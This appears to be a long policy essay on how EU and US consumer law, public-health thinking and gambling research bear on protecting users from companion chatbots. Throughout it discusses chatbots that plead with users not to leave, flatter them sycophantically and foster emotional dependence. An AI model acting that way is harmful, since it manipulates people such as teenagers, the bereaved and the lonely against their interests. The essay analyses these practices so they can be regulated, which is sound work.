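On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would keep the substance of the old rules and add new ones, including rules on manipulative and addictive design. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state and replace 27 national versions of the directive. It is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

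As the blog quotes it, the new Article 5(3) would change the list of reasons for vulnerability to "disability, age, credulity", or any "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The last part comes from the directive's rules on aggressive practices, where it is one factor among several. In the new Article 5(3), it could decide whose reaction counts.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the change because it recognises that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as categories such as age and disability. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the digital rights group European Digital Rights (EDRi), is more critical in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, where she discusses the issue under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable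 is no longer enough". Her examples of situational vulnerability are financial pressure, exhaustion, emotional distress and loneliness. Many people in these situations would struggle to show that their circumstances were grave enough to impair their judgement.

Which of these views is right depends on what the proposal is compared with. Compared with the 2005 list, the new wording mostly adds people, since children and disabled people would qualify without showing that their circumstances were grave. A person with a short illness could lose out, however, because they might have an infirmity but not a disability and would then have to meet the gravity threshold. The proposal looks narrower than the Commission's 2016 guidance, which accepted a person's situation, or the market itself, as a source of vulnerability without requiring that the circumstances be grave.

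Raymond would gain the most, because bereavement is plainly a misfortune. The company could still argue that a man who deals competently with the pension office has not lost his judgement. He would also have difficulty if the law still requires a clearly identifiable group, because recently bereaved users of a general assistant are hard to identify from outside. The proposal's rules on personalised advertising and pricing do not oblige companies to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable. Callum would qualify by age, as he does now, and nothing would change for Joanne. An adult who has simply been lonely for years may have no specific misfortune to point to, and many of the people at risk of emotional dependence are probably in this position.

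Two other changes may matter more for affective AI than the new definition. Sibony and colleagues note that the proposal expressly treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. This confirms an existing interpretation of the directive and would make it easier to challenge a plea that keeps somebody in a free conversation.

The proposal would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, its list of practices that are always unfair includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A chatbot that pleads with its user to stay every time they say goodnight does something very similar, although a court might not treat its words as part of an interface. If these rules do cover such pleas, they would protect Callum, Raymond and Joanne alike. For addictive features, however, the proposal relies largely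 on letting users turn them off.

### The AI Act's bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already bans some forms of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that do so by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". The Commission's 2021 proposal mentioned only age and disability, and legislators added social or economic situation later.

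Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it. Consumer law has no such requirement, so a practice that tricks people into a subscription can be unfair even if the subscription does them no harm.

Goutbeek doubts that the AI Act's bans will have much effect on companions. Users know that they are talking to a chatbot, so a companion that gradually makes them dependent through constant agreement is not using a subliminal technique in any conventional sense. He argues that proving purposeful manipulation requires proving intent, which is difficult when the behaviour emerges from training rather than deliberate programming. The conversations are also private, so regulators cannot easily see what happened.

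The problem of intent is probably smaller than Goutbeek suggests. Both bans cover systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if this was not their objective, and under the Act's recitals a company need not have intended the harm. The word "purposefully" is still an obstacle under the first ban, but it does not appear in the second. The recitals also include harm that accumulates over time, as harm from emotional dependence can.

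Proving harm is the more serious obstacle. A regulator would have to show that the distorted behaviour in particular caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to cause it. Experiments show that a plea changes behaviour, but researchers have not settled whether heavy use causes lasting harm.

Callum again has the best case. His age covers him, and if the chatbot's pleas regularly keep him up past midnight, the lost sleep and its effect on his schoolwork might add up to significant harm, though an unwanted subscription probably would not. Raymond would have to argue that bereavement is a specific social situation, but the recitals' examples are people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities, which suggests that legislators had lasting social disadvantage in mind. Joanne could rely only on the ban on manipulative techniques, and as long as she is content and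 well, she could show little harm.

### Deception and unfairness in American law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices and applies separate tests for unfairness and deception.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. A company is not responsible for every foolish misunderstanding. The statement cites an older case in which the FTC remarked, for example, that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But when a company targets a particular audience, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that audience would understand the message. An exaggerated promise of a cure can therefore be deceptive when a company addresses it to terminally ill people, even if healthy people would not believe it.

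If Callum's app is aimed at teenagers, the FTC would consider how a reasonable teenager understands a chatbot that claims to be lonely. Raymond uses a general-purpose assistant, so the FTC would consider a reasonable adult instead, and his grief would probably make no difference. The chatbot's plea does not deceive Joanne, because she knows that software wrote it. Deception law is poorly suited to cases where a reply influences people who are not mistaken about anything, as the experiments on goodbyes suggest it can.

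Under the FTC Act, a practice can be unfair without creating a false belief. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The test does not list vulnerable groups. But in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC gave the example of undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as selling fraudulent cures to people seriously ill with cancer.

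According to the same statement, substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. This is a considerable obstacle to applying the standard to affective AI. Raymond feeling worse after talking to the chatbot would probably not count by itself, but a subscription he was pressured into buying or a risk of self-harm could. A significant risk of concrete harm can be enough even if the harm is uncommon, and so can a small harm to many people.

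The benefits the FTC must weigh depend on which practice it challenges. Companions appear to help some users, so a case against companions in general would have to show harm that outweighs that help. A case against pleas to stay at the end of a conversation would be much easier, because enjoyment did not explain why people stayed in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

The FTC is investigating AI companies, but there is little sign that emotional harm is the focus. CBS News (October 2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations and had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The request about safeguards could cover how a chatbot treats a user in distress, so the investigation might still extend to emotional harm.

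An earlier inquiry is closer to the subject. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers and how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry also focused on young users, so it is more relevant to Callum than to Raymond.

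### Whether an off switch makes harm avoidable

A company accused of unfairness can argue that the harm was reasonably avoidable if the user could have switched off late-night messages or chosen a cooler tone. This defence has a basis in principle. The FTC explained in 1980 that it normally expects people to make their own choices in the market, and that it steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free decision-making, not just because people choose badly.

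In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court explained that consumers can reasonably avoid an injury if they have reason to anticipate it and the means to prevent it. An off switch gives users the means to prevent harm, but it does not give them reason to anticipate it.

A case against Amazon illustrates the difference. In 2016 a federal court found the company liable for charges that children had run up without their parents' consent inside apps, many of which were advertised as free. Amazon had pointed out that it offered parental controls, but parents who do not know that a free app can charge them have no reason to look for a setting that prevents it.

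By this reasoning, a switch would be a weak defence against a complaint from Raymond. He opened the assistant to write letters and had no reason to expect that he would grow attached to it. Callum's parents are in much the same position as the parents in the Amazon case, because they think he is gaming. Callum may know about the switch, but it makes little sense to rely on a lonely 15-year-old to turn off his only companion. Joanne knows about the switch and can use it, but she leaves the feature on because she likes it. If it harmed her, the company could fairly say that she could have avoided the harm.

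The hardest case is the user who knows that the chatbot is doing harm and knows which setting would stop it, but still does not change it. On a literal reading, this user had a reason to act and the means. But if the product caused the user's dependence, the company helped create the obstacle to changing the setting, and the FTC's 1980 statement treats obstacles created by the seller as a reason to intervene. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment to warm chatbots grew even as the chatbots' appeal faded, which suggests that such obstacles are real. However, the effects in their trial were modest, and most people can presumably still change a setting when they want to, so a regulator would need evidence about dependent users in particular.

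The same question arises under the proposed Digital Fairness Act. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some addictive features might be unlawful as manipulation even if users can opt out of them, and argues that an off switch "should never become a convenient defense for manipulation". Companies could use their records to help answer this by checking how many of the people who chat past midnight every night have ever opened the opt-out setting, and how many of those who turned the feature off soon turned it back on.

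## How much a protection asks of the person it protects

An off switch protects only the people who use it. Public health measures have the same problem, because many people never read the leaflet, attend the screening or finish the tablets. Public health researchers distinguish between who a measure is for and how much those people have to do before it helps them.

### Helping a few people or changing things for everyone

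In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) compared two strategies for preventing disease. The high-risk strategy finds the people most likely to fall ill and helps them individually, for instance with tablets for high blood pressure. The population strategy lowers everyone's risk slightly, for instance by getting manufacturers to put less salt in bread. A chatbot company following the high-risk strategy would look for users who seem dependent and offer them support. Under the population strategy, it would make the chatbot less clingy for everyone.

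Rose gave priority to the population strategy, because many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In his figures on Down's syndrome, the risk for a mother aged 40 to 44 was nearly 20 times the risk for a mother under 30. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all babies, so they had 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome, compared with 13% for mothers of 40 and over.

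It is also hard to predict who will fall ill. In a British heart disease project that Rose describes, 2% of the men had both known risk factors and early signs of disease. More than a fifth of these men had a heart attack within five years, but they accounted for only 12% of the heart attacks in the project. The people who turn up for screening are also often those at least risk, a weakness that matters for users who do not seek protection.

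The population strategy has its own drawback, which Rose called the prevention paradox. A measure can greatly benefit a population while doing very little for any one person in it. Most people who wear a seat belt all their lives never need it. They therefore have little reason to make an effort, so a population measure that relies on effort is likely to disappoint.

### Leaflets and flour

Adams, Mytton and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable* that how well a measure works, and for whom, depends largely on how much effort it requires. Researchers now call this the measure's agentic demand, meaning how much a person must notice, understand, decide and do before the measure helps them.

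Adams and colleagues' main example is folic acid, which reduces the risk of spina bifida if a woman takes it before and early in pregnancy. If a health service hands out leaflets recommending supplements, a woman has to see the leaflet, read it, understand it, buy the supplements and take them. Adams and colleagues assume, purely for illustration, that a fifth of the remaining women drop out at each step, which leaves 33 in every 100 after all five. If millers add folic acid to all flour instead, a woman only has to keep eating bread, and the same rate of loss leaves 80.

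Small differences between people also multiply over several steps. Suppose 90% of well-off women and 70% of poorer women get through each step. After one step, the share of well-off women remaining is 1.3 times the share of poorer women. After five, 59% of well-off women are taking folic acid, compared with 17% of poorer women, a ratio of 3.5. Adams and colleagues cite research in which information campaigns widened the gap in folate levels between richer and poorer women more than fortified food did.

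The leaflet and the flour are both population measures, so a measure meant for everyone may not reach everyone. Measures for high-risk users can also differ in how much the user has to do. A company that suspects a user is dependent could show him a helpline number, which he has to ring, or stop his chatbot from flirting with him, which requires no action from him.

### Whether demanding measures widen inequality

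Researchers call it intervention-generated inequality when a measure widens the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged people by helping the advantaged more. *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries* (Hayre, Canning and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 systematic reviews of measures ranging from cash payments to health apps, and reports such inequality only among measures that demand a lot from the people they are meant to help. Programmes that taught people to manage their own long-term illnesses, for example, mainly helped those with better literacy unless the organisers tailored them to poorer patients.

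This finding is weaker than it sounds. Most of the reviews of high-demand measures found no such inequality, and one front-of-pack food label, Nutri-Score, helped disadvantaged shoppers most. Many of the reviews of low-demand measures did not compare richer and poorer people, so they could hardly have found a widening gap. Smoking bans require little of the people they protect and reduced children's exposure to smoke at home by 28%, but the one study that compared social groups found that only households with higher-skilled jobs benefited. Hayre and colleagues rated just three of the 35 reviews as high quality, and few of the underlying studies were randomised trials.

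Garrott, Ogilvie and colleagues (2024), in *Development and application of the Demands for Population Health Interventions (Depth) framework*, replace the simple split between high and low demand with three questions:

- Do people have to change their routine to come across the measure?
- Does it work through social norms, knowledge, money, surroundings or medicine?
- Do people have to engage with it knowingly to benefit?

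The framework has three questions, with two, five and two possible answers, which gives 20 categories. People can benefit from fluoride in tap water without changing their routine or consciously engaging with it, but an online fruit and vegetable diary requires them to do both.

The MRC Epidemiology Unit's *The Demand of Population Health Interventions (Depth) tool* applies its framework to 31 diet and exercise interventions. How much an intervention demanded of people seemed to be related to its effect on inequality but not to its overall effectiveness. Two categories of intervention, both of which worked by changing what people know or believe, tended to widen inequality. Three categories made no difference to inequality, and 15 had too little evidence to judge. No category convincingly narrowed it. The framework is difficult to apply. When pairs of experts independently classified the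 same interventions, their agreement was moderate at best, and on two of the seven items it was no better than chance.

All this research compares people by income, education or occupation, but Callum's parents may be rich, and Raymond handles his pension letters competently. The results are relevant to Callum and Raymond only if loneliness, grief and dependence use up people's capacity to act, as poverty does. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

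### From 1,000 dependent users to 27

Suppose that a companion app has 1,000 dependent users and offers a tool that limits late-night chats. All the figures here are invented.

| Step | Share who get through | Users left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the tool | 60% | 600 |
| Think it applies to them | 30% | 180 |
| Find it | 50% | 90 |
| Use it | 50% | 45 |
| Keep it on | 60% | 27 |

The tool ends up protecting fewer than 3% of the people who need it, even though no single step looks disastrous. Improving one step doesn't fix this. If every user noticed the tool, 45 would end up with it on, and if everyone who noticed it thought it applied to them, 90 would.

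If the company instead turns the limit on for everyone and 70% of the dependent users keep it on, it covers 700 of them, about 26 times as many. The limit may not help everyone it covers, and the 27 who chose the tool probably want it to work. But even if it helped all 27, the default would help more people as long as it benefited at least one in 25 of those who kept it. A more serious worry is that the 300 who turn it off may include the most attached users.

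In practice, people drop out. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that flags worrying chatbot replies, such as flattery or claims to have feelings. Of the 134 people who qualified, only 45 installed the extension and completed both weeks of the study, although the researchers paid up to $100 for taking part. Some of the others may have objected to having their chats recorded rather than to the effort.

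### Ranking the protections on chatbots

The table ranks seven protections from most to least demanding. The order is a judgement, and a well-designed version of one protection could be easier to use than a clumsy version of the one ranked below it.

| Measure | What has to happen before it helps |
|---|---|
| Parental controls | A parent finds out about the chatbot, sets up the controls and connects them to the account the child really uses |
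| Off switch | The user suspects that a feature is doing harm, finds the setting, changes it and doesn't change it back |
| Helpline link | The user reads it while in distress and contacts a stranger |
| "This is an AI" notice | The user reads it, draws a conclusion and works out what to do differently |
| Break reminder | The user reads it and stops chatting |
| Protective default | The user leaves the setting alone |
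| Removed feature | Nothing |

Notices, helpline links and break reminders appear on the screen without any effort from the user. In the Depth framework's terms, this only makes the protection easy to come across, and the user still has to engage with it knowingly.

Proposals for safer chatbots often mix measures that users must act on with measures that protect them automatically. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends that teenagers' companions let users delete memories, and also that they never express jealousy or neediness when a user leaves. Callum would have to decide to erase a shared history that he values, but he would benefit from a companion that doesn't plead with him even if he never learned about the change. The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports the idea that changes of this kind can work, because altering the model's warmth altered people's attachment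 without any action on their part.

Protections that require less of users often leave them less choice. Lobstein and Gabrijelčič (2024), in *A policy assessment tool to identify causes of inequities*, describe a ladder of interventions from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which runs from giving people information to eliminating a choice. They consider measures at the information end the most likely to increase inequality. "This is an AI" notices are at that end, and removing features is at the other. However, some removed features, such as chatbot messages that make users feel guilty for going to bed, were never a meaningful choice because nobody selects them.

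### What notices do

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that users know they are talking to an AI. Just before the requirement took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a notice disclosing this on 1,500 British adults, who had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent one.

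The problem was that the notice gave people no new information. Almost everyone who saw it remembered it, but at least 98% of people in every group, including the one that saw no notice, knew they had been talking to an AI.

A third group saw the same notice together with the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them and to hide that aim. This cut the shift in views to 6.3 points. A companion app could make a similar disclosure, such as "this character's instructions are to keep you talking". But the effect might wear off with repetition, and it would work only if companies told the truth about their instructions.

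Warnings seem to work less well when the chatbot is flattering the user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that it was an AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, sometimes with an added line about harm to relationships and well-being. These warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but did not reliably make them less sure they were right or more willing to repair the relationship, though the results don't rule out a small effect.

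The stronger warnings also left people feeling just as understood and cared for, which may be why the chatbot still influenced them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. In the invented example, the tool loses most users at this step.

Neither experiment measured attachment. The closest result is that people who saw the stronger warnings said they were slightly less likely to use the chatbot again (by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations). They were reporting their intentions after one conversation, and the effect may not hold for someone like Raymond after months of conversations.

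Frequent reminders could even do harm. New York and California both require them, but the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that telling an isolated person that their only source of support isn't human may make them feel more alone (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). People may also confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder could encourage attachment. Their paper is an opinion piece, not a trial, but it identifies a group that the experiments did not study, and an average effect of zero could hide harm to that group.

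More specific warnings might persuade more people that a risk applies to them. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which tailored health messages worked better than generic ones for several behaviours. Elangovan and colleagues tested a browser extension that highlighted the exact words that had raised a concern. Nearly all of its 45 users said they became more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in how the group behaved. One participant did report a change after seeing how often the chatbot flattered them: "I stopped putting so much emotion into my responses and prompts."

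### Break reminders and parental controls

OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users "gentle reminders during long sessions" on 4 August 2025 (9to5Mac, *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, 2025). The closest evidence on whether such reminders work is TikTok's test of a prompt that appeared by default after 60 minutes of use in a day. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to court documents reported by Michigan Public (2024). One project manager described the feature's goal as "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

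These figures come from Kentucky's case against TikTok, and the state had every reason to select damaging documents. An average could also hide a larger effect on a few people. Still, a drop of 1.4% is tiny. TikTok's prompt was on by default but made little difference because people had to act on it, which they would not have to do if the default ended the session.

The parental controls that chatbot companies offer can require very little of a child, but only because they require a lot of a parent. Garrott and colleagues call people in this position informal gatekeepers, and a measure that depends on them fails if they do nothing. It is unclear how many parents use the controls. Callum's parents don't know about his app, and even if they found its controls, the company might treat his account as an adult's because of his false birth year. Parental controls are most likely to protect children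 whose parents already pay close attention to what they do online, and these are probably not the children at greatest risk.

### When harm falls on a few

Rose's argument for population-wide change depends on how risk is spread. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that when many cases of a disease occur in a high-risk group, focusing on that group can be more efficient.

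Emotional harm from chatbots may also be concentrated among a few users. Suppose an app has a million users, 10,000 of them heavy, and one in ten heavy users comes to serious harm. That makes 1,000 cases. If one in 10,000 of the other users comes to harm, they add 99 cases, and heavy users account for 91% of the total. Changing the product for the other 990,000 people would then prevent little of the harm. But if one in 1,000 of them comes to harm, they add 990 cases, about half the total, and Rose's argument applies again.

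The case for changing everyone's product therefore depends partly on whether the risk to ordinary users is closer to one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The existing trials are too small to show which, and OpenAI's estimate of how many users show heightened attachment does not separate heavy users from light ones.

If nearly all the harm falls on users like Callum, that favours a measure that requires little effort from them and affects only heavy use, such as a limit that begins after two hours of chatting late at night. Most people would never reach that limit. An off switch would still not help Callum, because concentrated harm does not make demanding tools any better at reaching the people it affects.

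### What other users lose

An off switch barely affects people who don't need it, but a default or a removed feature affects everyone, including people who were never at risk. If the app with 1,000 dependent users has another 99,000 users, and 70% of each group keep the late-night limit, it covers 700 dependent users and restricts 69,300 other people. Some of those other people work night shifts, and some use the chatbot for harmless pleasure.

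Rose recognised that when each person gains very little from a preventive measure, even a small risk can outweigh the gain. He cited a trial in which clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, his argument for population measures won general acceptance, but his warnings about them "seem to have been lost".

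A similar mistake is possible with chatbots. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked with moderately warm models, so a rule that made very warm chatbots somewhat less warm could increase attachment for every user at once.

Rose suggested that removing an unnatural exposure, such as polluted air, is probably safe, but that anyone who wants to add something new, such as a drug, should first produce evidence that it does no harm. By this standard, companies don't need much more research before they stop their chatbots from pleading with users who say goodbye. Regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human are an addition, so legislators should have tested them on isolated people before requiring them. Warmth and memory are harder to classify, because many users value them and get comfort or practical help from them.

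Adams and colleagues answer the general complaint about lost freedom by arguing that people's food choices were never entirely free, since habit, price and availability already shape them. Chatbot companies likewise choose how warm a product is before anyone opens it. This weakens the claim that a protective default interferes with a natural state of affairs, but users may still lose something when the default changes.

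Some of the people a protection makes worse off will be users who don't seek protection. If a company makes its assistant less warm by default, Raymond, who has never opened the settings, will probably just find it less pleasant to talk to.

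## Voluntary and imposed limits in gambling

Gambling is the closest tested parallel to companion AI. Both are designed to hold people's attention, and both seem to do most of their harm to a small group of heavy users. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) followed new customers of a Finnish gambling site and found that the median loss among the most active tenth was about 20 times the median for all customers who lost money.

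Most of the tools that gambling sites offer are forms of pre-commitment. The gambler decides in advance how much money or time to spend, and the site enforces that decision. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) explains that people in the middle of a session can be too excited or absorbed to stop, so they should decide while calm. A deposit limit caps how much a customer can pay into an account over a day, a week or a month. A time-out blocks the account for a while, and self-exclusion blocks it for a year or more.

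### Who uses the tools

*Patterns and Correlates of Consumer Protection Tool Use* (Heirene, Vanichkina and Gainsbury, 2021) examined a year of records for 39,853 customers of six Australian betting sites and found that 83% used no consumer protection tools that year. The betting industry's representative body paid part of the study's cost but had no role in the analysis.

| Tool | Length of the block | Customers who used it | Share of its users who were in the heaviest-betting quarter |
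|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit limit | None | 15.8% | 31% |
| Short time-out | Hours to 6 months | 1.57% | 69% |
| Long time-out | 6 months to 1 year | 0.55% | 66% |
| Temporary self-exclusion | 1 to 5 years | 0.16% | 66% |
| Permanent self-exclusion | 5 years or more | 0.57% | 71% |

Other estimates are similar. A 2020 survey by Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, put the use of financial limits at 8%, according to *User Audit of Gambling Operator Websites* (Collerton, Dercsényi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy. *Setting limits on expectations* (Heirene and Wohl, 2025) gives a typical range of 1% to 17%. It also reports that in a more recent sample of about 25,000 Australian customers, only 8.5% had an active deposit limit in January 2024.

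People in the field often call these figures alarmingly low, but Heirene and Wohl ask, "Low compared to what – and for which players?" Many people gamble only occasionally or keep to a budget in their heads. The median customer in the Australian records bet on 12 days in the year and lost about 66 Australian dollars, and would probably gain little from a deposit limit. According to surveys that Heirene and colleagues cite, between 2.7% and 11.1% of online gamblers have significant problems, so a take-up of 16% could include all of them or hardly any. The total in *More than one million UK players set deposit limits* (Evans, 2026), which counts limits set during ten years of Safer Gambling Week campaigns, also doesn't show how many of the players who set them had gambling problems.

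Most gamblers who do not use financial limits know that they exist. In the 2020 survey published in the Gambling Commission's *How the consumer engages with safer gambling opportunities*, 41% of gamblers had not heard of financial limits, while 51% had heard of them but never used one. When Collerton and colleagues watched six people try out gambling websites, the participants thought the safer gambling tools were useful for people with gambling problems but did not consider using any themselves. The sites did not always help, and one told its customers that their default deposit limit was £100,000.

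### Making customers choose

In May 2019, Australia began requiring betting sites to make every customer either set a deposit limit or actively decline one before they could bet. Five of the six sites in the study by Heirene and colleagues already had some version of the requirement, so the researchers could measure its effect only at the sixth, which supplied data on 850 customers. The number of limits set there in a month rose from 4 to 187, according to the University of Sydney, where the researchers work.

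This is a big change for a cheap measure, but the 187 limits covered at most 22% of the site's customers, since some people may have set more than one. Heirene compared the result to the rise in organ donation when countries presume consent. However, presumed consent makes people donors if they do nothing, while the Australian scheme set no default limit and required customers to answer the question before they could bet.

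The other five sites are a reason for caution, because the share of their customers who had set a limit, without using a time-out or self-exclusion, ranged from 1.2% to 27%. Some of these customers may have made their choice before the study year began, but how a site words and places the question probably also affects the share.

Many limits did not last. The University of Sydney reports that of the roughly 6,000 customers who set a limit, half left it unchanged and a quarter loosened it. One in eight "decreased or removed" the limit, a category that includes people who tightened it, so the share who removed it is unknown. A looser limit took effect only after two weeks, which evidently did not deter the customers who chose one.

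Regular bettors seem to loosen their limits more often. Hing, Browne and colleagues surveyed 3,141 of them in *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment for online wagering in Australia* (2022). Half of those with a deposit limit had raised it in the past year, and 37% had a limit at least twice their usual deposit.

### More limits but the same losses

The Finnish trial tested whether getting more people to set limits reduces what they lose. Ivanova and colleagues worked with a publicly governed gambling company in the Åland Islands, which randomly assigned new customers to see a prompt to set a limit at one of three moments or not at all. Customers prompted at registration saw the message "Smart players keep track of their spending" and were asked to set a weekly limit. They could choose any amount or postpone the decision. Over 90 days, the researchers followed 4,328 people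 who mainly played online slot machines.

| When the prompt appeared | Set a limit | Limit-setters who later raised or removed it | Limit-setters who reached it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.5% | 40.6% | 74% |
| At registration | 45.0% | 31.4% | 47% |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% | 29.2% | 53% |
| After the first deposit | 21.9% | 39.0% | 61% |

The prompts greatly increased limit-setting, and earlier prompts increased it more. They had no detectable effect on losses. Prompted customers were as likely to lose money as unprompted ones, and those who lost money lost about as much. The same was true of the most active tenth of customers, for whom a reduction would have mattered most.

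Part of the explanation is that most customers gambled little. More than a quarter never came back after their first day, and the median customer gambled on three days. Customers who did need a limit could remove it through a link in the message that appeared when they reached it, and the change took effect after a week. They could also have gambled on another site, which the trial could not observe.

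The trial may still have failed to detect a small benefit. The prompts led about 29 more customers in every 100 to set a limit. If the limits had cut those customers' losses by a tenth, the average loss would have fallen by only about 3%, a drop that a trial of this size could easily miss.

The Finnish trial also helps explain why researchers disagree about limits. Heirene and Wohl call the evidence that limits prevent harm robust, while Ivanova and colleagues cite three systematic reviews that found no clear evidence. Many of the encouraging studies compare people who chose to set limits with people who did not. In the trial, customers who set a limit at registration and kept it lost less than those who set none. But customers who raised or removed their limit lost more, and the prompted groups as a whole lost as much as everyone else. The differences in losses may mostly reflect that cautious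 gamblers kept their limits and heavy gamblers did not.

Timing probably matters more than wording. Hing and colleagues spent the first half of their project finding the message bettors liked best, then texted it to people who had no deposit limit. The message made no difference to how many set one. They also describe an earlier trial that messaged existing customers of betting sites, in which only 161 of 26,560 participants set a new limit after a prompt. Most of these people had already declined to set a limit at least once before the prompt.

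### Whether voluntary tools reach people at risk

Gamblers who seek out protective tools are often the ones who need them. Around two thirds of the Australians who used time-outs or self-exclusion came from the quarter of customers who bet most heavily. In a survey of 1,249 regular bettors by Hing and colleagues, 39.5% of problem gamblers had a deposit limit, compared with 18.4% of people without gambling problems. In the Finnish trial, among customers who received no prompt, those who set a limit lost more than those who did not, so seeking a limit may be a sign of problem gambling.

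The Gambling Commission found it encouraging that the tools reach the groups most at risk. It also warned that "there will always be customers that are experiencing harm" who never use any of them, partly because many people with a gambling problem do not recognise it. The Commission did not estimate how many such customers there are.

In the Australian data, the heaviest-betting quarter contained about 10,000 customers, of whom at most 777, or fewer than 8%, used a time-out or self-exclusion during the year. About a fifth used a deposit limit. Heavy betting is not always harmful, since some of these people could presumably afford it. But about 60% of the problem gamblers in the survey by Hing and colleagues, who were willing to answer questions about their gambling, had no deposit limit. The regulator's optimism and its warning are both justified, because high-risk gamblers are more likely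 than others to use the tools, but most still don't. For this reason, the regulator also expects operators to look for signs of harm themselves.

An intervention can also reach people without helping them. In the trial by Hing and colleagues, 18.4% of the people who had no limits at the start set a deposit limit, whether or not they received the messages. The researchers suspect that the opening survey had made people think about their betting. The new limits had no significant effect on spending or harm, but a four-week trial with 77 people could have detected only a large effect.

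### Imposed limits and other operators

If people will not set limits or keep to them, a government can impose one. Norway's state-owned operator, Norsk Tipping, caps each customer's losses at 20,000 kroner (about $2,000) a month. Auer and Griffiths summarise a survey of 2,352 of its online customers, in which four fifths viewed the limit positively and very few had gambled elsewhere after reaching it. Higher-risk players were more likely to have gambled elsewhere, but Heirene and Wohl report that only 16% to 18% of them had. The survey probably missed people who had left Norsk Tipping for good, and it measured what players thought of the limit rather than whether it reduced harm.

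Sweden's limit was easier to avoid because it applied separately to each operator. From July 2020, in response to the pandemic, customers could deposit no more than 5,000 kronor (about $560) a week for online casino games. *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* (Håkansson, Sundvall and Lyckberg, 2022) surveyed customers who had reached the limit at the state-owned operator Svenska Spel. Of the 372 who knew about the limit, 83% had gambled with more than one operator since it began.

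| Reported change after the limit | Moderate-risk and problem gamblers | Other gamblers |
|---|---|---|
| Gambled less overall | 38.9% | 36.6% |
| Gambled more overall | 10.6% | 2.0% |
| Played more online casino games with other operators | 42.0% | 18.8% |
| Considered the limit a good thing | 55.8% | 41.6% |

The at-risk gamblers were much more likely than the others to take their casino play to other operators. Even so, nearly four times as many of them reported gambling less overall as reported gambling more, so displacement seems to have weakened the limit's effect without cancelling it. Svenska Spel ran the survey, which had no control group. Many customers probably had accounts with several operators before the limit, so the 83% does not measure how many moved because of it. The at-risk gamblers also liked the limit more than the others did, which suggests that some people who would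 never set a limit themselves may be glad to have one.

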